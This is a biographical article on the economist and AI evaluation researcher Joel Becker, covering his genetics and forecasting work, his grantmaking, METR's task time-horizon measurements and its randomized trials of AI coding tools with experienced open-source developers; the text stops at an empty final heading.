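# Joel Becker's career in economics and AI evaluation

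## From economics to AI evaluation

Joel Becker is an AI evaluation researcher who trained as an economist. Becker's best-known work comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do and whether they could cause large-scale harm. At METR, Becker co-led a randomized trial of AI tools with experienced programmers and co-wrote research on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Becker had earlier worked on genetic prediction, forecasting, cost-effectiveness estimates and grantmaking. By September 2026, Becker's staff page on METR's website listed Becker as former technical staff.

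METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI systems act as people intend. METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, led the center's evaluations team, which became a separate organization in late 2023. According to METR's page *Beth Barnes*, Barnes had earlier worked at OpenAI, where the work included checking code-writing models for misaligned behavior before release.

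Becker explained METR's name and purpose on Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers. "Model evaluation" covers capabilities, or what a model can do, and propensities, or what it will actually do given that ability. "Threat research" connects both to particular ways AI could do catastrophic damage. In its report on OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, METR argued that the model was not capable enough to cause such damage. That argument would fail for a more capable model, and the case for safety would have to rest on the model's propensities and the protections around it. METR now gives less priority to autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets itself up and controls resources on its own, and more to the possibility that AI speeds up AI research inside a company.

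METR is funded by donations rather than by the companies it assesses. Its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, and its other donors include individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR does depend on the companies' cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have worked with it on trial risk assessments and have given it access to models.

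### Economics and genetics

Becker studied economics and econometrics at the University of Bristol and then became a predoctoral fellow at Harvard and the National Bureau of Economic Research, according to AI Engineer's conference speaker biography, *Joel Becker*. Predoctoral fellows usually work full-time on research for senior economists before starting a doctorate. Becker then pursued graduate study in economics at New York University. Becker was also a visiting researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists studied how to do the most good with limited resources, and co-owned a statistics consultancy for professional soccer teams.

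Becker appears to have left New York University without a doctorate. Becker was a first-year Ph.D. student there in spring 2021 and had a job in the Bahamas by summer 2022. A funding proposal from autumn 2023 described Becker as "previously" a Ph.D. student at the university. The AI Engineer biography mentions graduate research there but no degree.

Becker's main publication from these years is in genetics. In *Resource Profile and User Guide of the Polygenic Index Repository*, Becker, Burik and colleagues (2021) set out to make DNA-based prediction easier for social scientists to use and interpret. Becker is the first of more than forty named authors. The paper lists New York University as Becker's affiliation, but its acknowledgements credit Becker's support to a fund awarded to the Harvard economist David Laibson, so the work probably began during the predoctoral fellowship.

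A polygenic index is a single number that predicts a trait from a person's DNA. Researchers first run a genome-wide association study, which estimates how strongly each of millions of genetic variants correlates with the trait. They then multiply the number of copies a person carries of each variant by that variant's estimated weight and add up the results. Larger studies estimate the weights more accurately. The first index for educational attainment drew on about 100,000 people and predicted about 2% of the variation in years of schooling; the third predicted about 12%.

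Building such indexes takes time, and privacy rules restrict researchers' access to the largest studies. An index will also look more accurate than it is if the people under study contributed to its weights. Different teams used different methods, which made their results hard to compare. The repository's team built the indexes itself with one method, excluded each dataset when calculating the weights for that dataset, and drew on results from the genetics company 23andMe that most researchers could not obtain. For the very large UK Biobank, the team split the sample into three parts and built each part's index with the help of the other two. The first release covered 47 traits in 11 datasets, including height, asthma, risk tolerance and subjective well-being.

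The team started with 53 candidate traits and kept those for which it expected an index to predict more than 1% of the variation. The expected share was

E(R²) = (h²)² / (h² + M/N)

where h² is the share of variation that the measured variants could explain with perfect weights, N is the number of people in the association study, and M is the effective number of independent variants, which the team set at 60,000. As N grows, M/N shrinks towards zero and the expected share rises towards h². An index from a finite study always falls short of that ceiling.

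The paper's theoretical contribution starts from this shortfall. It gives the name "additive SNP factor" to the predictor that perfect weights would produce (a SNP is a single-letter difference in DNA). The index that researchers actually have is this factor plus random error, rescaled. The size of the error follows from two quantities that researchers can estimate:

ρ = √(h² / R²)

Here R² is the share of variation that the actual index predicts. In a regression with the index as the only explanatory variable, the error shrinks the estimated effect by a factor of ρ, so multiplying by ρ recovers the effect of the underlying factor. When the regression includes other variables that correlate with the index, their coefficients are biased too, and the correction has to adjust all the coefficients together. The team released a software tool that makes this correction.

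Becker and colleagues applied the correction to an earlier study of schooling among 8,537 older Americans. In that sample h² was about 0.25 and R² about 0.10, which puts ρ near 1.58. The correction raised the additional schooling associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in the index from 0.844 to 1.318 years. With parents' education added to the regression, the estimate rose from 0.619 to 1.104 years. The share of the link between the index and schooling that parental education appeared to explain fell from 27% to 16%, because in the uncorrected regression parental education had captured part of the genetic factor that the noisy index missed.

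The correction assumes that the error in the index is unrelated to the other variables in the regression. It also does not show that an association is causal, since genes may be associated with schooling because of how people's surroundings respond to them. The indexes covered only people of European ancestry, because the large studies had recruited few others. Becker and colleagues also warned that indexes for behavioral traits will never predict any one person's outcome very precisely. *An Updated Polygenic Index Repository* extends the repository to 61 traits and 20 datasets and adds estimated indexes for parents, which help researchers separate the effect of a person's own genes from that of family background.

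### Forecasting, refuges and a prediction market

The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work meant to improve the long-run future, records in its *May 2021* (2021) grant report a $42,000 grant to Becker for "research into forecasting and pandemics" during the Ph.D. at New York University. The grant was meant to replace three years of teaching salary so that Becker could do research instead.

Becker's application named three projects. One, with the economist Rajeev Dehejia, would use expert forecasts to choose where to try out development programs. Another would test the accuracy of long-range forecasts in artificial settings, for example by asking people to predict real historical events whose outcomes they did not know. The third would compare ways of getting forecasts from people, weighing accuracy against the cost of training and rewards. None of the projects was specifically about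 pandemics.

Ozzie Gooen, who wrote the evaluation, thought Becker could plausibly become a successful academic but had doubts about the topics. The topics were fairly standard in academic economics, which made advisers easier to find, but Gooen expected the most valuable forecasting work to combine theory with advanced software. Gooen approved of the questions in Becker's drafts and called the work "very early-stage". Gooen was most uncertain about what Becker would do afterwards. Becker left the university before the three years ended.

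By mid-2022 Becker was working for the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed that November. Becker ran the foundation's program for fellows and visitors in Nassau, aimed at people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its guests included the team behind Manifold Markets, a site where people bet play money on future events. Within weeks of joining the site, Becker had the highest profit of any user.

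Most of that profit came from one market, on how much money users would give through Manifold's new charity program in a month. Donations in the first week pointed to a total of about $1,000, and later figures to about $700. Becker noticed that a single donor could change the answer. The plan ran as follows:

- Becker slowly pushed down the price of the outcomes below $1,000 and bought the range from $1,000 to $5,000, at a pace meant to look like careless betting.
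- When other users guessed what was happening and bought the same range, Becker sold to them and bought $5,000 to $10,000.
- Becker also bought higher ranges, both as protection against anyone with a similar plan and as a bluff to draw other bettors upward.
- At the last moment Becker donated $4,200, which brought the total to $5,004.

The bluff failed, and Becker still held many worthless shares in outcomes above $10,000 at the end. The profit was 30,332 mana, the site's currency, worth about $303 as a charitable donation. Becker had wanted to start giving more to charity again, but when the interviewer asked whether a gift of about that size had always been the plan, Becker only pointed to the final total, just over the $5,000 line. Becker also admitted that topping the leaderboard was a way to impress friends. According to the Manifold interview, some of Becker's earlier gains came from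 inside knowledge picked up while the site's team was in Nassau.

Becker has since played the ranking down. On Latent Space, Becker corrected a host who had used the word "superforecaster", told the story of the charity market, and concluded that listeners "should have less respect for my forecasting". That is fair, because Becker chose the outcome of that market, so the result isn't evidence of forecasting skill. The episode does show that Becker was good at anticipating how other people would react to an incentive.

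In August 2022 Becker also organized SHELTER Weekend ("Safe Haven to Evade Long-Term Extinction Risk") in Oxford with the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. The meeting was about civilizational refuges, protected places where people could survive a global catastrophe and from which they could rebuild. The organizers looked for engineers, managers, disaster planners and biosecurity researchers. They wanted to know how large a refuge would have to be to add anything to existing shelters, whether it should be able to develop medicines, and who would run it in the years before a disaster. They also hoped the meeting might lead to a new organization. One participant later published a 47-page report on the discussions.

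### Qally's and the first work on AI capabilities

After FTX, Becker founded Qally's, a nonprofit consultancy that builds quantitative models, such as cost-effectiveness estimates, for charitable projects. In 2023 it produced several such models for AI safety and biosecurity organizations. Two funders had turned down Becker's request for general support that year, and Becker thought they were right, because a paying client shows that somebody wants the analysis.

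One project that autumn was an estimate of the annual cost of airborne disease in the United States. Vivian Belenky and Richard Bruns had already done much of the work. Qally's offered to add the largest missing part, the harm from long COVID, at about $60 an hour for at least 60 hours. The estimate was meant for advocacy, because Belenky and Bruns believed that a large figure for the burden of everyday illness, including colds, would do more than a warning about future pandemics to persuade policymakers to invest in technologies for cleaner indoor air, which would help against both.

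One potential funder asked whether any decision-maker would use the number, and Becker promised to answer later. Another liked the prospect of a single headline figure. Becker agreed that it was attractive but thought opponents could more easily undermine a figure based on a shallower analysis. The project raised $8,000 in its first months, and its funding page shows no finished estimate.

At about the same time, Becker began forecasting the capability gains from post-training enhancements, which are improvements made to an AI model after its main training, such as giving it tools, better instructions or software that lets it work through a task in steps. Becker's online profile listed this as the current AI project and described building models for decision-makers "in AI and bio". If such enhancements can make an AI model much more capable, safety tests of the bare model understate what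 its users will soon be able to do with it. This project was the closest to AI evaluation of all Becker's work before METR.

### Grants through Manifund

Becker was meanwhile a regrantor for Manifund, a charitable funding platform that gave him a budget to award at his own discretion. Austin Chen, who helps run Manifund, had been a guest at the program in Nassau. The ledger in Manifund's *Joel Becker* shows the first deposit and the first grants in 2023, and Becker's own account of the first round refers to that year. He later dated the round to the second half of 2022, but he must have meant 2023.

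| Project | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, coverage of China and AI (Jordan Schneider) | $17,550 | 2023 round |
| Good Ancestors Policy, expenses (Greg Sadler) | $10,000 | 2023 round |
| ALERT (Nuño Sempere) | $8,000 | 2023 round |
| Research on AI consciousness and moral status (Robert Long) | $7,200 | 2023 round |
| Organizing for a moratorium on frontier AI (Holly Elmore) | $2,500 | 2023 round |
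| The Base Rate Times (Marcel van Diemen) | $2,500 | 2023 round |
| Mapping neuroscience and AI interpretability (Zhonghao He) | $1,750 | 2023 round |
| Explainer on a Chinese internet emergency center (Alexa Pan) | $1,500 | 2023 round |
| AI Digest | $71,700 | 2025 |
| "Model tinkering" by thebes | $17,500 | 2025 |
| Career transition into AI safety research | $32,000 | 2025 |
| Model attack selection and offensive cyber horizons | $41,000 | Around the end of 2025 |
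| General career support | $38,000 | Early 2026 |
| Lyptus Research, bridge funding | $149,980 | Spring 2026 |

Becker had gone into the first round with a theory about where a part-time grantmaker might do better than others. With an unusually large professional network and no deep expertise in any one field, Becker planned to back people rather than projects, as at the Nassau fellowship. Becker later judged this "pretty wrong". Only the grant to Sadler came from asking the network for recommendations, and only the grant to Long relied on something Becker knew privately. Becker guessed at several reasons. Good leads seem to come from talking to people in person, and 2023 had been an isolated year. The $50,000 budget was also too small for the best kind of suggestion, that a particular person should start a particular organization. The people Becker asked for leads were not in the habit of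 looking for them.

Becker was happier with the choices themselves. The strategy had been to move quickly, comment in public and pick grants that other funders would miss because they were small, politically awkward or unknown. Becker was the first donor to nearly all the projects, and most later raised significant money elsewhere, with ChinaTalk the main exception. Becker also noted that other regrantors had deferred to these judgments. This support from others is evidence that informed people agreed with Becker, but it is weaker than evidence that the projects worked, and some later donors may have been following Becker's lead.

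Becker was also unsure how far the model could grow. Becker felt able to hand out about $1 million a year part-time, but thought returns had dropped sharply after roughly the first $10,000. The Long grant was the best of the round, and Becker had known from the first day that it was worth making. After that grant, a funder who trusted Becker was making a bet on "my taste, not a bet on my private information".

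The later grants were much larger and closer to the field Becker was working in by then. The Lyptus Research project alone received almost three times as much as the whole first round. AI Digest makes public demonstrations of what AI systems can do, and the cyber project, like METR's work on task length, uses the idea of a "horizon".

### The move to METR

It is unclear when Becker joined METR. Becker told Latent Space that a 2023 METR presentation, which included an early sketch of the now familiar graph of AI progress, predated Becker's time there. The AI Engineer biography gives Becker's affiliation as METR in 2025. But a bibliographic database entry, *Joel Becker*, lists Becker as a co-author of RE-Bench, METR's November 2024 comparison of AI agents with human experts on research engineering tasks.

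The two dates need not conflict, since research papers often credit outside collaborators and Becker ran a consultancy that took on this kind of work for other organizations. Becker was therefore contributing to METR's research by late 2024 and was on its staff in 2025, but it is unclear whether the job began before 2025. Becker kept the consultancy after joining. In March 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's seminar notice, *Reconciling Impressive AI Benchmark Performance with Limited Developer Productivity Impacts* (2026), listed Becker both as technical staff at METR and as founder and chief executive of Qally's.

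## Measuring AI by how long tasks take people

Becker's first METR papers measured AI systems against the time that skilled people need for the same work, which puts easy and hard tests on one scale. Scores on standard tests are hard to interpret, because 60% on one test may reflect more ability than 80% on another. New models also reach top scores on each test quickly, so no single test can track progress for long.

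That scale comes from three papers. RE-Bench (November 2024) covers research engineering, and HCAST (March 2025) covers a wider range of computer work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) combined tasks from both with a set of very short ones. Becker is the third author of RE-Bench, after Hjalmar Wijk and Tao Lin; the second author of HCAST, after David Rein; and the third author of the third paper.

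According to the contribution notes in the combined study, Becker led human baselining and data collection for RE-Bench and HCAST and contributed some early data analysis code. A human baseline is a skilled person's timed attempt at a test task. The notes also credit Rein with overseeing the HCAST baselining, Kwa with most of the analysis code and West with the first analysis. Barnes helped develop the basic concept, and the researcher Richard Ngo had proposed a similar measure in 2023.

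### Timing the people

RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems. One is to write faster code for a graphics chip. Another is to predict the best design for a model using only experiments that use less than a fiftieth of that model's computing budget. People had eight hours per problem and were told to score as high as they could.

In the combined study, the pass mark was the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o3 reached it 40% of the time and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 4% of the time. People could use AI tools on these problems, so the pass mark may be higher than it would have been without them.

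HCAST stands for Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks. The combined study used 97 of these tasks, in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. The shortest, such as finding a fact on Wikipedia, take people about a minute, and the longest take about 30 hours. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing stock trades by a factor of 30.

METR hired contractors to attempt both sets. The contractors had an average of about five years' relevant experience, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. On HCAST, they worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. About 460 attempts at the 97 tasks produced 286 successful baselines. On the same tasks, o3 succeeded 65% of the time, and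 the first version of GPT-4, from March 2023, succeeded 23% of the time.

Because of the bonuses, a contractor facing a hard task could often earn more by guessing or giving up and moving on to the next one, so many human failures do not reflect a lack of ability. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, although METR paid for up to eight hours per task. Taken literally, that would put o3, at about 110 minutes, ahead of the people whose times set the scale. Kwa and colleagues considered the human figure artificially low.

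### From task times to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The calculation has four steps:

1. People attempt each task. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. This average gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would.
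2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software that lets it run commands. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. A logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

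where t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and β is 0.6 for each doubling of task length. A four-hour task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the exponent is 1.2 and the chance of success is about 23%. For an 80% chance, the task must be about 2.3 doublings shorter than the horizon, or about 12 minutes long. The gap is typical of real models, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

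The oldest models failed almost everything in HCAST and RE-Bench. To include them, the team wrote 66 tasks that take people between one and 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. METR employees timed these with a separate web tool, because the usual setup adds several seconds or more to each attempt. The full suite had 170 tasks, and 21 of the HCAST tasks relied on researchers' estimates instead of human baselines.

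In the 2025 results, the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. If that trend continued, the longest horizon would reach one working month, or 167 hours, around mid-2029.

Kwa and colleagues were more confident in the growth rate than in any one model's horizon. If the suite's tasks are unusually easy, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate changes little. The growth rate also matters more for forecasts. In one of their calculations, halving the starting horizon delayed the predicted date of a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time delayed it by 4.8 years.

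### Limits and robustness checks

The hours in a model's time horizon describe how difficult tasks are for people, but a five-hour horizon is often taken to mean that the model works on its own for five hours. Becker told Latent Space that the idea would be easier to explain if models solved every task in zero or five minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete.

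The choice of tasks is a more serious problem, and Becker said people "are right to be worried" about it. METR staff wrote some of the tasks and outsiders submitted others for a reward, so the suite is not a random sample of work. Automatic grading makes large evaluations practical, but it excludes work that a program cannot easily score. Becker also expected models to have much shorter time horizons on tasks that require vision.

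METR responds that similar growth appears elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues applied the method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, and again found exponential growth, with a doubling time of around 70 days. They suspected this was too fast because the benchmark's time estimates for its easiest problems seemed too low. Later METR work found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizons, so the evidence for rapid growth is broader than the evidence for any particular horizon.

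Becker's next reservation was about context, the background knowledge that experienced employees have of a project. METR wants each task to be fair to a model that sees only the instructions, so a skilled outsider must be able to complete it. Becker thought this requirement excluded much real work, which depends on a detailed understanding that nobody has written down.

Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on a handful of real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One job, adding simple comments to ten files, took a maintainer under five minutes and a contractor about an hour and a half, and the models failed at it in all of about 30 attempts. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of work by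 a new hire or freelancer, and perhaps to a few minutes of work by someone who knows the project. However, the sample was tiny.

METR's tasks are also neatly scoped. Becker and his METR colleagues call real work "messy" because its goals are vague, conditions change and mistakes can be permanent. Becker thought this difference helped explain the results of the trial of AI tools with experienced programmers.

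Kwa and colleagues scored the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of messiness. Each additional point lowered success rates by roughly 8%, even after accounting for task length. But progress was similar on the messier and cleaner halves of the suite. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. This is reassuring only for a narrow range of messiness, because the average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues put writing a good research paper at between 9 and 15.

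A 50% success rate is also too low for much practical use. METR replies that 80% horizons had almost the same doubling time, 204 days, so the choice of threshold hardly affects the trend. METR cannot yet measure 99% horizons well, because that would take many more tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result. The 50% is an average across tasks, and success rates on individual tasks can be very different. On tasks close to its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

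Counting only people's successful attempts makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because those who would have needed longest tend to drop out. This understates the models' horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain human times and found that accounting for failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, which supports METR's greater confidence in the slope. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, which could also change the doubling time.

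Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned the time-horizon scale. In data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR argues that an exponential trend fits the data far better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That is a good reason to describe past growth as exponential, but it does not mean that every doubling is an equal gain in ability.

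### Time Horizon 1.1 and the November 2026 update

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks in the suite. METR (2026) responded in January with Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and brought the total to 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31.

| | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
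| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The long-run trend barely changed, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models released before 2023, but the recent trend became steeper. The new tasks lowered the estimates for early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thought the new suite probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in tasks rather than the models.

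METR also had human baselines for only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated how long people would take on the rest. Becker had led this kind of data collection, which is expensive for long tasks because a single attempt can take a professional several days. The long tasks are now what distinguish the best models from one another.

The estimates soon became very uncertain. In March 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She did not take the exact figure literally, because the suite had few very long tasks and the model could do nearly all of the others. In May, METR warned on its public chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

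METR published its next major update on November 20, after Becker had left. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research and development. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". The 11 contributors include Barnes but not Becker.

The update includes tasks that are much longer and more open-ended. Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news outlet The Information, that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If so, horizons have been growing nearly twice as fast as the 2025 trend of doubling every seven months.

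The models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. In one test, they designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, they graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Such tasks begin to fill a gap in the original suite, which relied on automatic grading. They also bear directly on whether AI can take over AI research, because the choice of a research direction is hard to score and may take a long time to prove valuable.

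## The trial of AI tools with experienced programmers

METR's benchmarks measure what AI systems can do alone. Becker's next METR study measured how much AI helps skilled programmers working on their own projects. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI tools. METR published the study in July 2025, and the result applies to the tools of February to June that year.

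Becker and Nate Rush designed and led the project and share first authorship. Rush, also of METR, had co-authored HCAST and the time-horizon paper. Beth Barnes gave feedback and guidance. David Rein, HCAST's first author, contributed substantially to the writing and framing. Rein had earlier led the work on GPQA, a 2023 set of graduate-level science questions that became a common test of AI models.

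### How the trial worked

The 16 participants were regular contributors to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The projects included the Haskell compiler and the machine learning library scikit-learn, as Becker noted in the talk *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (2025). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. The average project had more than a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

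Each developer listed work that the project needed, such as fixing bugs or adding features, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. The developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI available and 110 without.

On the first group of tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR provided subscriptions and basic training because only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although 93% had used language models. On the second group, developers could not use any generative AI, including AI autocomplete, but could use search engines.

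The developers reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that other contributors requested in review. They usually recorded their screens. The researchers labeled 143 hours of recordings in steps of about ten seconds, which let them see how the developers spent their time and check whether they had followed the rules. The researchers found three cases of cheating in 54 recordings.

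This was a randomized controlled trial, in which chance decided whether developers could use AI on each task. If developers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the tasks that suited it, making it impossible to separate the tool's effect from differences between tasks. Random assignment gave easy and hard tasks the same chance of landing in either group. Every developer also worked under both conditions, so the trial did not have to compare faster developers with slower ones.

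The order also mattered: developers defined the tasks before the coin flip. Several earlier field studies had counted lines of code or completed changes, and AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, by making code longer or splitting one job into several.

### What the trial found

The quantity of interest was the percentage change in working time:

S = (expected time with AI allowed / expected time without AI) − 1

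In the raw averages, tasks with AI took 34% longer, but by chance those tasks were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and Rush used a regression to adjust for each task's forecast difficulty, which lowered the estimated slowdown to 19%, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The table applies each forecast and result to a task that would take two hours without AI.

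| | Change in time | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | −39% | 73 minutes |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | −38% | 74 minutes |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | −24% | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 143 minutes |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | 122 to 167 minutes |

On such a task, the developers believed that AI had saved them 24 minutes when it had added about 23. The outside experts did worse, although they had detailed information about the study and could earn money for accuracy. The developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take long (their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times), so their error was specifically about AI.

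Randomization supports a causal claim about these developers and tasks, but the 16 participants are not a representative sample of programmers, and the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. Estimates for individuals are weaker still because each developer had only about 15 tasks. When the hosts of Latent Space described one participant, Quentin Anthony, as the only one AI had made more productive, Becker replied that "we don't measure developer effects very precisely".

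### Why the developers were slower

Becker initially suspected a problem with the experiment, because an optional tool should not slow down people who use it only when it helps. The researchers then examined 21 possible explanations, using the recordings, interviews, surveys and comparisons between groups of tasks. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

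One of the five is over-optimism. Developers who believe a tool is saving them time will keep using it even when it isn't. The others concern the work itself. The developers knew their projects very well, and they lost more time on the kinds of task they had most experience with. Someone who already knows the solution may only need to type it, so explaining it to an AI system first adds work. Much of their knowledge was also unwritten, such as why an odd line of code had to stay for the sake of older users. The same kind of knowledge had explained the difference between maintainers' and contractors' times when METR earlier timed its own repository tasks.

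The projects' size and complexity made them harder for the AI tools, which sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code. The tools were also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and every developer reported having to modify AI-written code. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the result and doing the work by hand. In the labeled recordings, developers with access to AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, reviewing output and sitting idle. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time.

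Becker and colleagues called this analysis speculative because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably. They also listed claims that the trial did not support, including that AI fails to speed up most software developers, that it is unhelpful outside software, and that better models would not help these same developers. They thought AI might greatly speed up work on small new projects and unfamiliar code. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a basic web server. Becker believed that AI had helped with Becker's own work on smaller projects.

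### Criticisms and replies

Critics often blamed the slowdown on the developers' limited experience with the tools. Platformer described the disappointing results of such studies as partly "a skill issue", and cited a PwC survey in which 92% of daily AI users reported being more productive than their peers. The trial's participants also reported gains they had not made, which is a reason to distrust such self-reports. Developers who had used Cursor before the trial showed a similar slowdown, and performance did not clearly improve over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Becker and colleagues still considered it unclear whether inexperience explained the slowdown, and accepted that much more experience might produce a speedup.

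Platformer also objected that such studies lag far behind the tools. This objection is harder to answer, because the tools had already changed by the time METR published the trial.

Becker largely agreed with critics of the sample size and said that a small study should change people's beliefs only modestly. Becker was less persuaded by the concern that hourly pay could weaken the incentive to finish quickly. The recordings showed no convincing sign of this. Hourly pay also applied to both groups of tasks, so it could explain the slowdown only if people dawdled more when they had AI.

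The choice of tasks may also have biased the result. Participants said the tasks were normal for them but at "the small end" because of the two-hour limit, and the trial left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. Such tasks may suit AI better, but they may also suit an expert working alone, so the direction of any bias is unclear. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the study had methodological problems and selection effects, but that it was "quite plausible" that the tools of early 2025 had slowed developers on these tasks. The participant worried most that readers would misinterpret the result, and agreed when asked that the findings should make developers less confident in their sense of being faster with AI.

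### Repeating the trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The new recruits came from a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues, reported the results in February 2026.

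AI cut the returning developers' working time by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimate was a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so the raw figures do not establish a speedup. Becker and colleagues still thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, mainly because of what participants had told them. They considered the trial's own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

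The main problem was a selection effect, meaning that the developers and tasks in the study differed systematically from those it was meant to describe. More developers now declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI.

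Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI, and AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest. AI cuts the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the developer withholds the five tasks on which AI helps, even a perfectly run trial of the other five will show no saving. Becker also explained on Latent Space that researchers may see only the tasks on which developers did not expect much help. This would make the estimates too pessimistic about AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the inconvenience.

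Working time had also become hard to define. Developers now often gave a task to an AI agent and did something else while it ran, sometimes with several agents at once. The trial assigned one task at a time and assumed that the developer would work on it. If an agent runs for 40 minutes while its user works on another problem, it is unclear how many of those minutes belong to the first task. Becker said that developers had rarely worked this way around March 2025 and had submitted nearly all their tasks, so neither problem had been as serious in the first trial.

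An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers. The adjustment raised the estimated overall speedup from about 6% to about 20%. The analyst deliberately chose assumptions that favored large speedups and did not present 20% as a best guess. The trial's data are not enough to determine the true figure.

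### Other estimates from 2026

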